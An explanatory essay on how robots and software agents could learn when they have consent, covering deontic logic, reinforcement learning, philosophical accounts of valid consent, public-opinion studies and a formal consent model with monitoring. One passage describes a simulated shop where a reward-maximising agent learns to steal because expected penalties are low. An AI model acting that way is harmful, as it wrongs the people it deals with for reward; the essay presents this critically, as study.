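# How machines can learn when they have consent, and how to check what they learned

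## Background: norms, rewards and learning by observation

Machine ethics is the field of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how machines should behave toward people and other machines, and how to build machines that do. It overlaps with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values. Consent matters to both fields because it changes what a machine may do. Consent is an act or state of one party that makes it permissible for another party to do something that would otherwise wrong the first. For example, a nurse may wash a patient who has agreed but wrongs one who has refused, even if the movements are identical. The same is true of a robot doing the nurse's job. A machine that works among people therefore needs a way to learn when it has consent, and the people responsible for it need a way to check what it learned.

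In 2026 the problem arises for both robots and software. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) lists systems already in use, including driverless cars and robots that learn while working beside warehouse staff. *Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) describes care robots that keep people company and help with everyday tasks. A person who gives a software agent access to an inbox, a calendar or a bank account makes it technically able to do far more than they have agreed to.

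In early machine ethics, researchers mostly wrote rules in logic and had the machine reason with them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a more recent turn to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) sorts such research by which part of the learning system was altered, and puts 22 papers under the reward function and eight under the policy, the machine's rule for choosing actions. Much of this work therefore tries to produce ethical behaviour by adjusting the reward. Whether this can work for consent depends on what a permission is and what a reward can express.

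### What people want and what a machine may do

A norm is a standard that makes an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted for someone in some circumstances. Much AI research works with preferences instead. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the preferentist approach. Researchers treat human values as preferences, express them as a reward or utility function, and build the system to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the normative standards of its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They offer this as a research agenda and do not claim to have a decisive argument for it.

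The argument is easier to make for consent than for values in general, because what people consent to can differ from what they want. One patient may badly want to be clean but refuse to let a robot do the washing, while another may dread an injection but consent to it. A machine that went by wants alone would wrongly wash the first patient and withhold the injection from the second. A defender of preferences can reply that the first patient's refusal is itself a preference about who does the washing. That may be right, but the machine still has to find out what the patient has allowed, and it can't learn that from a record of what makes the patient comfortable.

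*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) sets out what a machine would need to handle norms. It defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough people in a community both follow and demand of one another. The demand separates norms from shared tastes. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do it, whereas people do insist that others queue for the coffee. An observer who only counted how many people did each could not tell which was the norm.

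Under this definition, the machine has to mark each norm as a prescription, a prohibition or a permission. It also has to recognise which context it is in, because norms are very local. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people to name the prescriptions that applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms applied to only one scene. The machine needs separate estimates of how many people follow a norm and how strongly they demand it, because people sometimes still demand a norm strongly after fewer of them follow it. When every available action breaks some norm, the machine needs to know how strongly people demand each one to decide which breach is least bad.

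Consent extends the context requirement to facts that an observer may not be able to see. An observer walking in could note most of the elements of context that Malle and colleagues name (the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role). But the observer could not see whether the patient agreed an hour ago, which determines whether the robot may touch the patient.

A machine can gather evidence of norms from explicit instruction, from what people do, from what they give up and others gain by doing it, and from approval or reproach. Each source is incomplete. People rarely state norms aloud or praise anyone for simply complying. Obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing to observe, which is a problem for consent, since people follow a norm against handling others without their agreement mostly by not doing it. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation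 alone will not produce a norm-competent machine. They recommend that designers supply a starting set of norms, which the machine then extends by observing, taking instruction and asking for advice.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what agents must, must not and may do. The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation alone and defines the rest from it. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then:

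- p is forbidden when its absence is obligatory: O(not-p).
- p is permitted when its absence is not obligatory: not-O(not-p).
- p is optional when neither p nor its absence is obligatory.

Given that obligations never conflict, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. Obligatory and optional acts are permitted. When a patient consents to a wash, their consent means only that washing is no longer forbidden. Whether washing is then optional or obligatory depends on something else, such as whether washing patients is the robot's job.

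A permission by itself gives no reason to act. An obligation rules out leaving the act undone and a prohibition rules out doing it, but a permission rules out neither, so a machine that knows only that it may open the window has learned nothing about whether it should. In the Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*, the philosopher G. H. von Wright follows ordinary usage in separating advice, recommendations and requests from norms, and describes the simplest permission as a toleration, in which whoever grants it "does not care" whether the other party does the act. Malle and colleagues apply the same idea to robot design. Prescriptions give the robot goals and prohibitions stop it from pursuing them, while permissions only affirm goals it already has. The reason to open the window has to come from something else, such as the room being stuffy.

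Von Wright also separates two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if nobody has forbidden it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has considered it and decided to allow it, or if the permission follows from the authority's other norms. New kinds of act keep appearing, so there will always be many that no authority has considered. For example, a care robot could record what its patient mutters in sleep, and quite possibly nobody has ruled on that. The recording is then only weakly permitted, which is not enough where consent is needed, because a patient whom nobody has asked has not agreed.

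Researchers disagree somewhat about whether norms come in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik, following the philosopher Selim Berker, hold that good and bad come in degrees but right and wrong do not. Malle and colleagues place norms on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). The two positions are compatible if the scale measures how insistently a community makes its demand, since that can vary even if the act itself is either forbidden or not. But the difference matters once a designer turns norms into rewards, because rewards are numbers and so always come in degrees.

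### The caregiving robot

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives an example that combines these ideas. A robot looks after an ailing person, who sometimes tells it that they want care or no longer want it, and otherwise says nothing on the subject. Once the person consents, the robot should give care until they withdraw consent. It should then hold back until they consent again. Silence therefore means yes or no depending on what the person last said. Because the robot's job is to provide care, consent makes care obligatory as well as permissible.

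### States, actions and rewards

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers usually describe the machine's situation as a Markov decision process. It has these parts, besides a state to start from:

- A set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment: the patient is in bed, the battery is at 40%, the patient is saying yes, or no, or nothing.
- A set of actions, such as giving care and holding back.
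- A transition function, P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot helps the patient out of bed, the next state might have the patient in a chair with probability 0.9 and still in bed with probability 0.1.
- A reward function, R(s, a, s′), which attaches a number to each such step. The designer might choose 1 for a step that ends with the patient in the chair and 0 for any other.
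- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The machine's aim is to make the discounted sum of its rewards as large as it can on average:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount keeps this sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 10.

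A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. "Help when the patient says yes, hold back when the patient says no" is an incomplete policy because it doesn't cover the states in which the patient says nothing.

The Markov property holds when the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. For example, if a robot's battery is at 40%, its charge a minute from now depends on that 40% and on what the robot does, not on when it last charged. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. When both conditions hold, the machine can choose the best action from the current state alone, which makes planning far simpler. Whether they hold depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state omits the battery charge, or whether a patient said yes earlier, the past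 matters again.

Permission is hard to represent in this scheme, even before considering memory. If the designer gives a permitted act a positive reward, the robot has a reason to seek it out, which permission alone doesn't provide. A reward of zero doesn't distinguish the act from one that nobody has considered. The designer can instead penalise the act only when consent is absent. This is closer to what consent does, but the robot may still act without consent if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

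### Learning from reward and learning by watching

In reinforcement learning, the machine starts without knowing which actions lead to reward. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table that estimates, for each pair of state and action, how much discounted reward will follow from taking that action in that state. The machine acts, observes the reward and the next state, and uses them to correct the estimate. After enough trials, it can pick the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states for a table, as in chess, a neural network produces the estimates instead.

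A machine that learns from rewards learns whichever behaviour earns it the most reward. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates this with a simulated shop. The shop sells a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. If the agent is caught stealing it, the agent loses 100. Leaving aside a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket yields 30, while stealing it yields an average of 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore yields more than buying whenever that chance is below 30%, and an ordinary learner will learn to steal.

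Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, such as a nurse's morning round. The learner is given the states, actions and transitions, but not the reward function. It looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be the best thing to do, or close to it. It can then use that function to work out its own policy, including for situations the nurse never met.

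People don't always choose what is best by their own standards, so many versions assume a demonstrator who sometimes errs. The usual assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss and criticise, is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options have utilities 1 and 0, the person chooses at random at β = 0, picks the better option about 73% of the time at β = 1, and picks it about 95% of the time at β = 3.

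Learning a reward function from observation appeals to researchers in machine ethics because nobody has to write the values down. But the learner picks up whatever values its demonstrator acts on, good or bad. As Arnold and colleagues point out, a learner that watched the thief in the simulated shop would learn to shoplift too. Even with a demonstrator who does nothing wrong, the learner ends up with a reward function and no statement of any norm, so the only explanation it can give for an action is that the action scored highest.

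In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little contrast this implicit approach with an explicit one, in which the machine learns the obligations and permissions themselves and can cite them to justify its actions. The explicit approach has its own difficulties. Often nobody has stated the norm, so the machine must extract it from behaviour. Even with a norm as plain as "do not steal", the machine must work out which actions count as stealing.

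## What consent is and when it is valid

### A power to release others from a duty

When someone rides off on another person's bicycle, the owner's consent usually determines whether they have borrowed it or stolen it. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) uses this difference to introduce consent to AI researchers. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote that consent turns "a theft into a gift", a phrase that *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* (Simons) describes as widely quoted.

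Philosophers call the ability to consent a normative power because a person who consents changes other people's rights and duties by choosing to. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares it with promising. A promise puts the speaker under a new obligation, while consent gives someone else a right they didn't have. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. Your agreement removes the traveller's duty to you not to take it. Taking the car might still be wrong for some other reason, such as the trouble it causes your family.

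Consent covers particular people and particular acts. *Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) describes a train passenger who lets a stranger take the seat beside her. Her consent doesn't allow anyone else to take the seat, or allow the stranger to borrow her newspaper.

Consent is easy to confuse with desire, benefit and acquiescence, which a machine could measure more readily. A patient may dread an injection and still consent to it. Manson notes that people may give or refuse consent on a whim or against their own interests, so proof that a wash would benefit a patient doesn't show that the patient has agreed to it. Acquiescence is merely going along with something. In one of Manson's cases, a woman nods and offers her hand to be kissed because the man has threatened to kill her if she doesn't. A recording of the nod alone would not be enough to distinguish it from real permission.

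Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked, whereas actual consent is consent they have given. Doctors treating an unconscious patient in an emergency have to go by what the patient would want because they can't ask. A robot beside a patient who is awake can ask. Even if it predicted the patient's answers correctly 95% of the time, it would still be predicting a decision the patient had not made. The same is true of software agents that act on predicted consent.

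Bolinger (2019) argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that desire, even if accurately predicted, could not replace consent. In an imagined world without consent, surgery is permissible only if the patient stably and autonomously wants it. If Arnold asks Beth for an elective operation but is insincere, or discovers partway through that he didn't want it after all, Beth will have seriously wronged him and will owe him compensation. She might therefore reasonably decline. In the real world, Arnold can take on the risk of being wrong about his own desires by consenting. A robot that touched patients based on its estimate of what they want would run the same risk as Beth each time.

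### Three accounts of consent

Philosophers largely agree on what consent does. They disagree about what a person must do to give it.

On the mental account, a decision is enough for consent. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act. A nod or a signature is evidence of that state, not part of it. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise must reach the other person to count as one, but deny that consent must. The main argument for the mental account is that consent protects a person's autonomy, so the person's own choice should settle whether they have consented. In an example Manson discusses, Hurd holds that a severely disabled person who can't communicate by any means can still consent, although nobody could ever know it.

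On the communicative account, consent is something a person does towards others. Manson argues that its purpose is to change a specific person's reasons for acting, and that nobody can do this privately. Dougherty (2019) argues in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that consent always needs public behaviour and that high-stakes consent needs communication. Some philosophers who hold this account think the right behaviour alone could be enough for consent.

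The hybrid account requires both the attitude and the behaviour. In *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) adopt it for a formal model of consent between people and software agents. They chose it because an agent can identify and keep track of a behavioural act.

Philosophers test these accounts with the example of an abandoned bag. A traveller leaves a bag at the airport and, once home, decides without telling anyone that it isn't worth going back for. A stranger then takes it. Defenders of the mental account say that the stranger hasn't wronged the traveller, who had already given the bag up, and that consent works the same way. On the other two accounts, a private decision is not enough for consent. Manson replies that the comparison is weak because abandoning a bag gives up a right against everyone, while consent makes an exception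 for particular people and acts.

Dougherty doubts that a private decision is enough even to abandon property. Harriet leaves a scarf at a party and decides not to collect it, but later changes her mind and asks for it back. She seems entitled to it, but she couldn't be if her private decision had already ended her ownership. A defender of the mental account could answer that Harriet never made a final decision. But then the stranger at the airport would have to know how final the traveller's decision was, which makes the account even harder to apply.

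Insincere consent divides the accounts differently. In another of Manson's cases, an employee owns a vintage motorcycle that she believes doesn't run. Her boss asks to ride it, and she says yes to win favour, though she would refuse if she thought it worked. It does work, and the boss rides it. The mental account implies that the boss rode it without consent, and so does the hybrid account, since the employee never waived her objection. If behaviour can be enough, the boss had consent. Manson finds it hard to see how the boss wronged someone who freely said yes.

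Insincere refusal is the more important case for a robot. A woman is privately happy for a suitor to kiss her hand, but says no because a richer suitor is watching. The first suitor kisses it anyway. On the mental account he has not wronged her, but Manson thinks he surely has. Manson seems right, and this counts against building a robot that overrides a spoken no because it detects willingness.

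Bolinger keeps part of each account. A person consents if they satisfy whichever account is correct for ordinary sincere cases, or if they communicate that they consent and don't cancel the message. An insincere yes therefore gives permission unless the other party's best evidence undermines it. To stop people consenting by accident, Bolinger accepts a behaviour as a signal only if the community generally knows what it means and people can avoid it without undue burden. Silence after "Say no if you object" would fail this test for a patient who struggles to speak after a stroke.

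### Acting wrongly and acting culpably

Alexander holds that whether someone acts wrongly in crossing another person's boundary depends on whether there was consent, while their culpability (whether they deserve blame) depends on what they believed. In Alexander's example, which Dougherty quotes, Jane decides to give up her lawn mower and leaves it in her driveway. Jim takes it, believing that it is still hers. He is culpable because he attempted theft, but he didn't steal the mower, since Jane had already given it up.

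Conversely, in a case of Bolinger's, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form with the patient's signature on it and says he saw the patient sign. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. The doctor would not be to blame for operating, but would still wrong the patient and owe compensation.

When a patient has given no sign of consent, all three accounts tell a robot to hold back, if only because acting without evidence would be culpable. They differ in what the robot would have to detect to know that it has consent:

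- On the mental account, it would have to detect a decision that no sensor registers. The most its designers can do is make it act on good evidence and accept that it will sometimes wrong a patient anyway.
- If communication is enough, it must recognise the behaviour and know what that behaviour means locally. Context matters here. Bolinger notes that in parts of the American Midwest a siren at 11 a.m. on Tuesday is a test, while at other times it means that someone has sighted a tornado.
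- On the hybrid account, the absence of any behaviour is enough to rule consent out, but the presence of the behaviour is not enough to confirm it.

The choice also affects how an auditor could check the robot afterwards. The auditor can look for a communicated yes in a recording, but would have to ask the patient whether they had also decided to consent. One reason Apeiron and colleagues give for requiring behaviour is that nobody could verify that consent existed, or that someone had violated it, if it were only a mental act.

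Renzo argues that full consent also requires the person who receives it to be sensitive to the giver's state of mind. On this view, consent without that sensitivity is defective, and the recipient owes the giver something, such as an apology or an explanation. A robot that washed a patient at nine every morning because of its timetable might happen to find the patient willing every time. Its record would look perfect even though it wasn't responding to the patient's consent.

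### What makes consent valid

Even a clear yes can fail to give permission. Hurd thinks a mental state is enough for prima facie consent, but accepts that youth, insanity or duress can remove its moral force. Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent and groups them using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Visibility and free will concern the social act; truth, capacity, cognition and attention concern the consenter's mind; and statutes, power and honesty concern the social setting. The last column of this table sorts the criteria by whether an observer could see them, which Singh doesn't do.

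| Criterion | What it requires | Can an observer in the room see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The person communicates their consent | Yes |
| Free will | Nobody coerces them | Partly: an open threat, but not an earlier or unspoken one |
| Truth | Their beliefs are true and complete | No: only what others tell them |
| Capacity | They are mentally fit | Partly: severe confusion shows, but milder impairment may not |
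| Cognition | They have the relevant beliefs and intentions | No |
| Attention | They are using their mental faculties | Partly: a patient may be visibly half asleep |
| Statutes | They meet legal criteria, such as a minimum age | Rarely, though records usually settle it |
| Power | The party seeking consent does not subjugate them | Partly: roles may show, but fear may not |
| Honesty | The party seeking consent does not mislead them | Only if the observer knows the facts |

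Visibility is the only criterion that an observer can reliably confirm by watching. Honesty is easier to check when a robot is the one seeking consent, because its operators can log everything it tells the patient and compare the log with the facts. They can't check whether the patient understood. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the example of a researcher who asks a man who has just had his first experimental injection whether the risks worry him. He answers that he is sure it is safe, because she is a doctor.

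The list also doesn't specify how much of each item is enough. Nobody has complete beliefs about a medical procedure, so no patient would validly consent if Singh's truth criterion literally required them. Some facts must matter more than others, and Alexander calls the question of what information valid consent needs difficult and undertheorised. A designer therefore can't simply give a robot the table as a checklist.

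### How ordinary people judge consent

*Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) gives developers reason for caution about trying to avoid these questions by training a machine on examples labeled by ordinary people. Philosophers and courts mostly hold that a lie about something important to a person's decision invalidates their consent. Sommers wrote nearly two dozen scenarios to find out whether the American public agrees. In each, one party insists on some condition, the other knowingly lies about meeting it, and the first agrees because of the lie.

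In one scenario, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank falsely tells her he is unmarried, and she agrees to sleep with him. Sommers asked 100 people whether Ellen gave consent, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average answer was 77. About a third answered 100, and only 12% answered below 50. The same people rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100 and his likeability at 13.

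The result held outside sex, in samples of between 37 and 97 people. The average consent rating was 67 for ankle surgery after the surgeon lied about insurance coverage, and 82 for a police search after officers lied about what they were looking for. It was 73 both for a study whose investigator lied about its purpose and for buying a house whose seller lied about termites. The lowest average, 49, was for a scenario in which a man lies about having HIV and infects his partner. Individual answers varied widely, but the pattern appeared in too many situations for one badly worded story to explain it.

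Sommers ran further studies to test whether respondents meant only that Ellen said the word yes, and concluded that people believe a deceived person has really waived their rights. People did think that coercion and incapacity invalidate consent. They also objected more to a lie about the nature of the act than to one about something tangential. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) notes that to complete this explanation, researchers need a way to measure what is essential to an act without relying on judgments about consent.

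People also misjudge how much pressure others feel to consent. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) made a highly intrusive request of 209 participants in two preregistered laboratory studies. Almost all of them handed over their phones for a search, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile page *Roseanna Sommers*. Far fewer people in a separate sample, who were only asked for their opinion, thought such a search reasonable. Reading participants their rights beforehand made little difference. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people who assess consent after the fact, such as judges, probably underestimate how hard it was to refuse.

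Putting a request in writing may increase the pressure to agree. In *Forms of Commitment* (Sommers and Bohns, 2026), people asked in writing to allow a phone search reported more pressure than people asked aloud. Participants in another of the studies saw written consent as more binding. A care provider that had patients sign for everything would therefore get better records, but the patients' consent might be less free.

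Suppose a developer trained a robot on care recordings that ordinary people had labeled for consent. The labelers would probably recognize open threats and obvious confusion, but they would often count a yes based on a lie as consent and tend to miss quieter pressure. The robot would learn that a visible yes is nearly always enough. In medicine, this would conflict with the law, since American courts have let patients sue for battery when a provider obtained consent by misrepresentation.

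The wording of the question also matters. Sommers's respondents generally said that Frank acted wrongly, even though "Ellen consented" might suggest that he didn't. A robot trained on judgments of wrongness would learn to avoid Frank's behaviour, but it wouldn't learn whether consent was the problem. More labels wouldn't settle which standard is correct, so the developer has to choose one before collecting them. If a norm is whatever a community demands, as Malle and colleagues define it, the public's view has some authority. But Sommers points out that what people think about consent doesn't determine what is right or what the law should be.

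### Whether consent can carry the weight placed on it

A broader objection is that consent often means too little to rely on, however well a machine detects it. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) argues that over roughly the past fifty years, American law has come to rely more on consent while the conditions for meaningful consent have got worse. Bargaining power is unequal, companies know far more than their customers, and psychologists have found consistent errors in how people decide. Levinson and Pozen call the result a crisis of consent, meaning that people have lost faith that consent can do what the law expects of it. They think stricter rules about consent will usually fail to protect vulnerable people, because the problem is the wider conditions under which people agree to things.

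Singh criticises the common practice in software of telling users what a company will do with their information and asking them to accept. Users can't work out how the company might combine or share the information, and they can't negotiate the terms, so they agree to whatever it offers. A patient in a care home may be in a worse position, because they depend on the robot's operator for help, can't inspect what the robot records, and may fear that if they refuse one thing they will lose another.

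Despite their objection, Levinson and Pozen call consent indispensable in a legal order that values autonomy. Their doubts count mainly against treating a yes as sufficient. Pressure and ignorance usually push people towards agreeing, so a refusal made in spite of them still deserves respect. Pressure and ignorance are therefore reasons to add protections, such as limits on what an operator may ask for, but they don't justify overriding a refusal. If a care home dropped consent and relied on the patient's interests instead, the home would probably decide what those interests were, even though its power over the patient was the original worry.

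This reply doesn't answer every case, because refusals can also rest on mistakes, as when a patient wrongly believes that the robot will hurt them. It also works better for a wash, where the patient can see what is involved and say stop partway through, than for letting the robot store a year of bedroom recordings. Agreeing to the recordings is much more like accepting a privacy notice, so Levinson and Pozen's objection largely stands there.

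## Conditions, purposes and withdrawal

Consent usually comes with terms. A patient may let a robot wash them on weekday mornings if the door is shut, but not let it record anything. Von Wright's chapter in the Gifford Archives offers a way to break such a permission into parts. The patient is its authority, the robot its subject, washing its content and weekday mornings its occasion. The shut door is an extra condition, so von Wright would call the permission hypothetical. A categorical norm has no extra condition and applies whenever there is an opportunity to act. An order to shut a window, for example, applies whenever the window is open.

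### What to assume when nobody has ruled

No set of terms covers everything a robot could do, so designers need a default rule for acts that nobody has considered. Such acts are permitted only weakly, whereas the patient's yes is a strong permission. Von Wright shows that the rule "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" can contradict itself, unlike "whatever is not forbidden is permitted". If nobody has ruled on the curtains, the first rule forbids the robot both to close them and to leave them open, because nobody has permitted either.

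A weaker rule avoids the contradiction by forbidding any act that nobody has permitted and always allowing the robot to refrain. This suits consent, since a robot that lacks permission to touch a patient can leave them alone. But if the rule covered every act, the robot would need permission to cross the room, so a designer would limit the rule to acts that would wrong someone who hasn't consented. Even then, it needs exceptions for emergencies such as choking.

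Granted permissions also vary in strength. Von Wright calls a permission a right if the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, and a claim if the authority orders others to make the act possible. A patient's consent is normally neither, so a nurse who switches the robot off halfway through a wash doesn't wrong the robot. Von Wright suggests that a permission that is neither, a bare toleration, is either a statement that the authority intends not to interfere or a promise not to. Consent to a wash is more like a statement of intention, because a patient who says stop halfway through hasn't broken a promise.

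### Conditions on consent and limits on its scope

In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha (2021) distinguishes limiting what consent covers from making the consent itself conditional. A patient who tells a robot "wash my arms but not my legs" has limited the scope. If the robot washes the legs, it exceeds the consent, which still covers the arms. A patient who says "you may wash me if my daughter has gone home" has made the consent conditional. While the daughter is still there, the robot may not wash even the arms.

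In Chadha's example, the condition is unrelated to the permitted act. Aliyah tells Beau on Monday that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she consents to his entering her apartment on Friday. If he doesn't visit, Aliyah has consented to nothing. Some philosophers would treat this condition as a limit on scope too, so that Aliyah permits only entry after a visit. Chadha replies that people can waive only rights they have, and Aliyah may have no right that concerns Beau's visits to his mother, but she does have a right over her apartment and can waive it conditionally.

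A machine also must not treat a condition as a goal. Chadha discusses a doctor who tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." If the nurse's task were to make that if-then statement true, the nurse could do so by killing the patient. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by holding that the doctor has given no command if the patient dies. Similarly, "you may wash me if my daughter has gone home" gives the robot no reason to send the daughter away.

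### A formal model of consent

Apeiron and colleagues turn these ideas into a data structure that a software agent can store and check. They represent each consent as a tuple:

$$\langle G, R, N, g_R, t\rangle$$

- G is the giver, such as the patient.
- R is the receiver, such as the robot.
- N is the set of norms they have agreed on.
- g_R is the goal that the receiver states when asking.
- t is the action. It consists of its effects, p, and the resource it uses or affects, r, over which the giver has rights.

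The agreed norms normally include an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation lets R perform the action while a condition c holds:

$$c = c_{det} \land \lnot c_{exp}$$

Here c_det is the start condition and c_exp is the expiry condition. If the patient allows a wash once the door is shut and until ten o'clock, the robot has permission when the door is shut and it isn't yet ten. In return, the commitment requires the receiver, R, to achieve the stated goal if R brings about the effects p. The parties can add further norms. For example, the owner of a car might lend it to a friend who is moving house but forbid them to park it outside their current home. Someone who gives consent without being asked needs no commitment from the receiver.

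Before acting, an agent works out who has rights over the resource. If it has neither rights nor existing authorisation, it must ask, state its goal and negotiate. Apeiron and colleagues allow for the stated goal to differ from the agent's real one, so the record contains the purpose the giver heard, which isn't necessarily the real one.

The worked example is the first version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which suggested who was in a photo. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists an allegation that the feature stored biometric data without consent, violating an Illinois law. In the model, the starting norms forbid Facebook from scanning a user's photo, storing biometric data from it or deleting the user's account. Facebook then asks to scan the photo for two purposes, suggesting a tag and collecting biometric data, and the user agrees only to the tag. The table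 shows the seven states a consent can be in and how this example could reach each one.

| State | What has happened | In the photo case |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties haven't yet agreed terms | Facebook asks to scan for both purposes |
| Deferred | They fail to agree | Facebook insists on both purposes, so it may not scan at all |
| Active | They agree, and the norms take effect | Facebook accepts that it may scan only to suggest a tag |
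| Unrealised | The consent expires before the action | The user deletes their account before the scan |
| Honoured | The receiver meets every agreed norm | Facebook scans, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
| Violated | Someone breaks at least one agreed norm | Facebook scans but suggests no tag |
| Renegotiate | One party withdraws | The user changes their settings before the scan |

Every state except Negotiating and Active is final. Refusing one purpose requires no extra mechanism, because the user's consent lifts only the ban on scanning. The ban on storing biometric data stays in force until somebody lifts it.

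### Whether a scan without a tag violates consent

Suppose Facebook scans the photo in good faith but its software recognises nobody, so it suggests no tag. Under the model, Facebook has violated the user's consent. Whether that is right depends on what the user meant by agreeing to a scan for tagging.

Facebook users who agreed to a face scan for tagging may have meant to limit the scan's purpose. If so, their consent covers an honest attempt at tagging that fails, but not a scan made to train a face-recognition system, even if a tag appears afterwards. Or they may have agreed to the scan and separately accepted Facebook's promise of a tag. In that case, if no tag appears, Facebook has broken its promise, but it still had permission to scan.

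The model's verdict fits best if the tag was a condition of the user's consent. Chadha defends this reading for an English case, *Linekar*, in which a sex worker consented on condition that the man pay her £25 afterwards, and he left without paying. The court held that her consent was legally valid, but Chadha argues that it should not have been, because the condition was never met. If photo tagging worked this way, nobody could know at the time of the scan whether the scan was permissible. Users could set such a condition, but probably few who accept a tagging feature mean to.

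The model would be more accurate if it distinguished the two kinds of breach. A receiver that breaks the authorisation has acted without permission, whereas one that breaks the commitment has failed to do something it promised. If a patient agrees to be lifted into a chair but ends up back in bed because the chair is broken, they can complain about the service, but not about being touched without consent.

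The model also sets no deadline for the tag suggestion, so the commitment counts as broken whenever the scan has happened and the suggestion hasn't. A monitor that ran between the two steps would record a violation. Because Violated is a final state, a tag suggested a second later wouldn't correct the record. Adding a deadline to each commitment would fix this.

### How long consent lasts

Apeiron and colleagues hold that time alone doesn't end consent. In their example, a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep. The child still has consent, because the parent has done nothing to change it and no expiry condition has been met. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could lend anything overnight. They take the example from the philosopher Robert Goodin, whose *Consent as an act of commitment* (2024) describes consent as two acts, an internal mental one followed by an external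 performative one. An act can have effects long after it is over, as signing a lease does.

Others think consent needs renewing, at least in some settings. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives each consent to a robot a start and an end. It also proposes that a robot obtain fresh consent before any irreversible action, and classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible. A care robot that followed this rule would have to ask a frail patient before every wash, whatever they had agreed to earlier. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats delegation to a software agent as valid only while the account holder continues to authorise it.

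The Apeiron model can represent either view through its expiry condition, so the two sides disagree only about which condition to assume when the giver hasn't named one. The car case is a poor guide to acts on a person's body, because the child's driving does nothing to the sleeping parent's body, whereas a patient who falls asleep during a wash can no longer say stop if it starts to hurt. A patient who agrees to have the robot turn them during the night, however, knows they will be asleep. For acts on the body, a sensible default is that consent lapses once the patient can no longer withdraw it, unless they agreed in advance to the act being done in that state.

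A robot that asked people to renew their consent every minute would also get many approvals that meant very little. Haklidir warns that people who face too many requests get used to them and approve without thinking.

### When withdrawal comes too late

Withdrawing consent is simple when the robot hasn't started. It is harder when the patient says stop while the robot is lifting them out of the bath. Their consent to the wash has ended, but letting go would injure them. The robot has to lower them safely because it has a duty not to drop people, rather than because they consented to the wash. The parties could settle in advance what stopping will involve and include it in the agreed norms.

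The monitoring procedure that Apeiron and colleagues propose can give the wrong result when a user withdraws consent, because it checks for expiry, violation, fulfilment and withdrawal in that order. Suppose the user withdraws after the scan but before any tag. If Facebook respects this and suggests nothing, the procedure finds a scan without a tag and records a violation. If Facebook ignores the withdrawal and suggests a tag before the next check, the procedure records the consent as honoured. To avoid these errors, it would have to check for withdrawal first and compare the time of the withdrawal with the time of each action.

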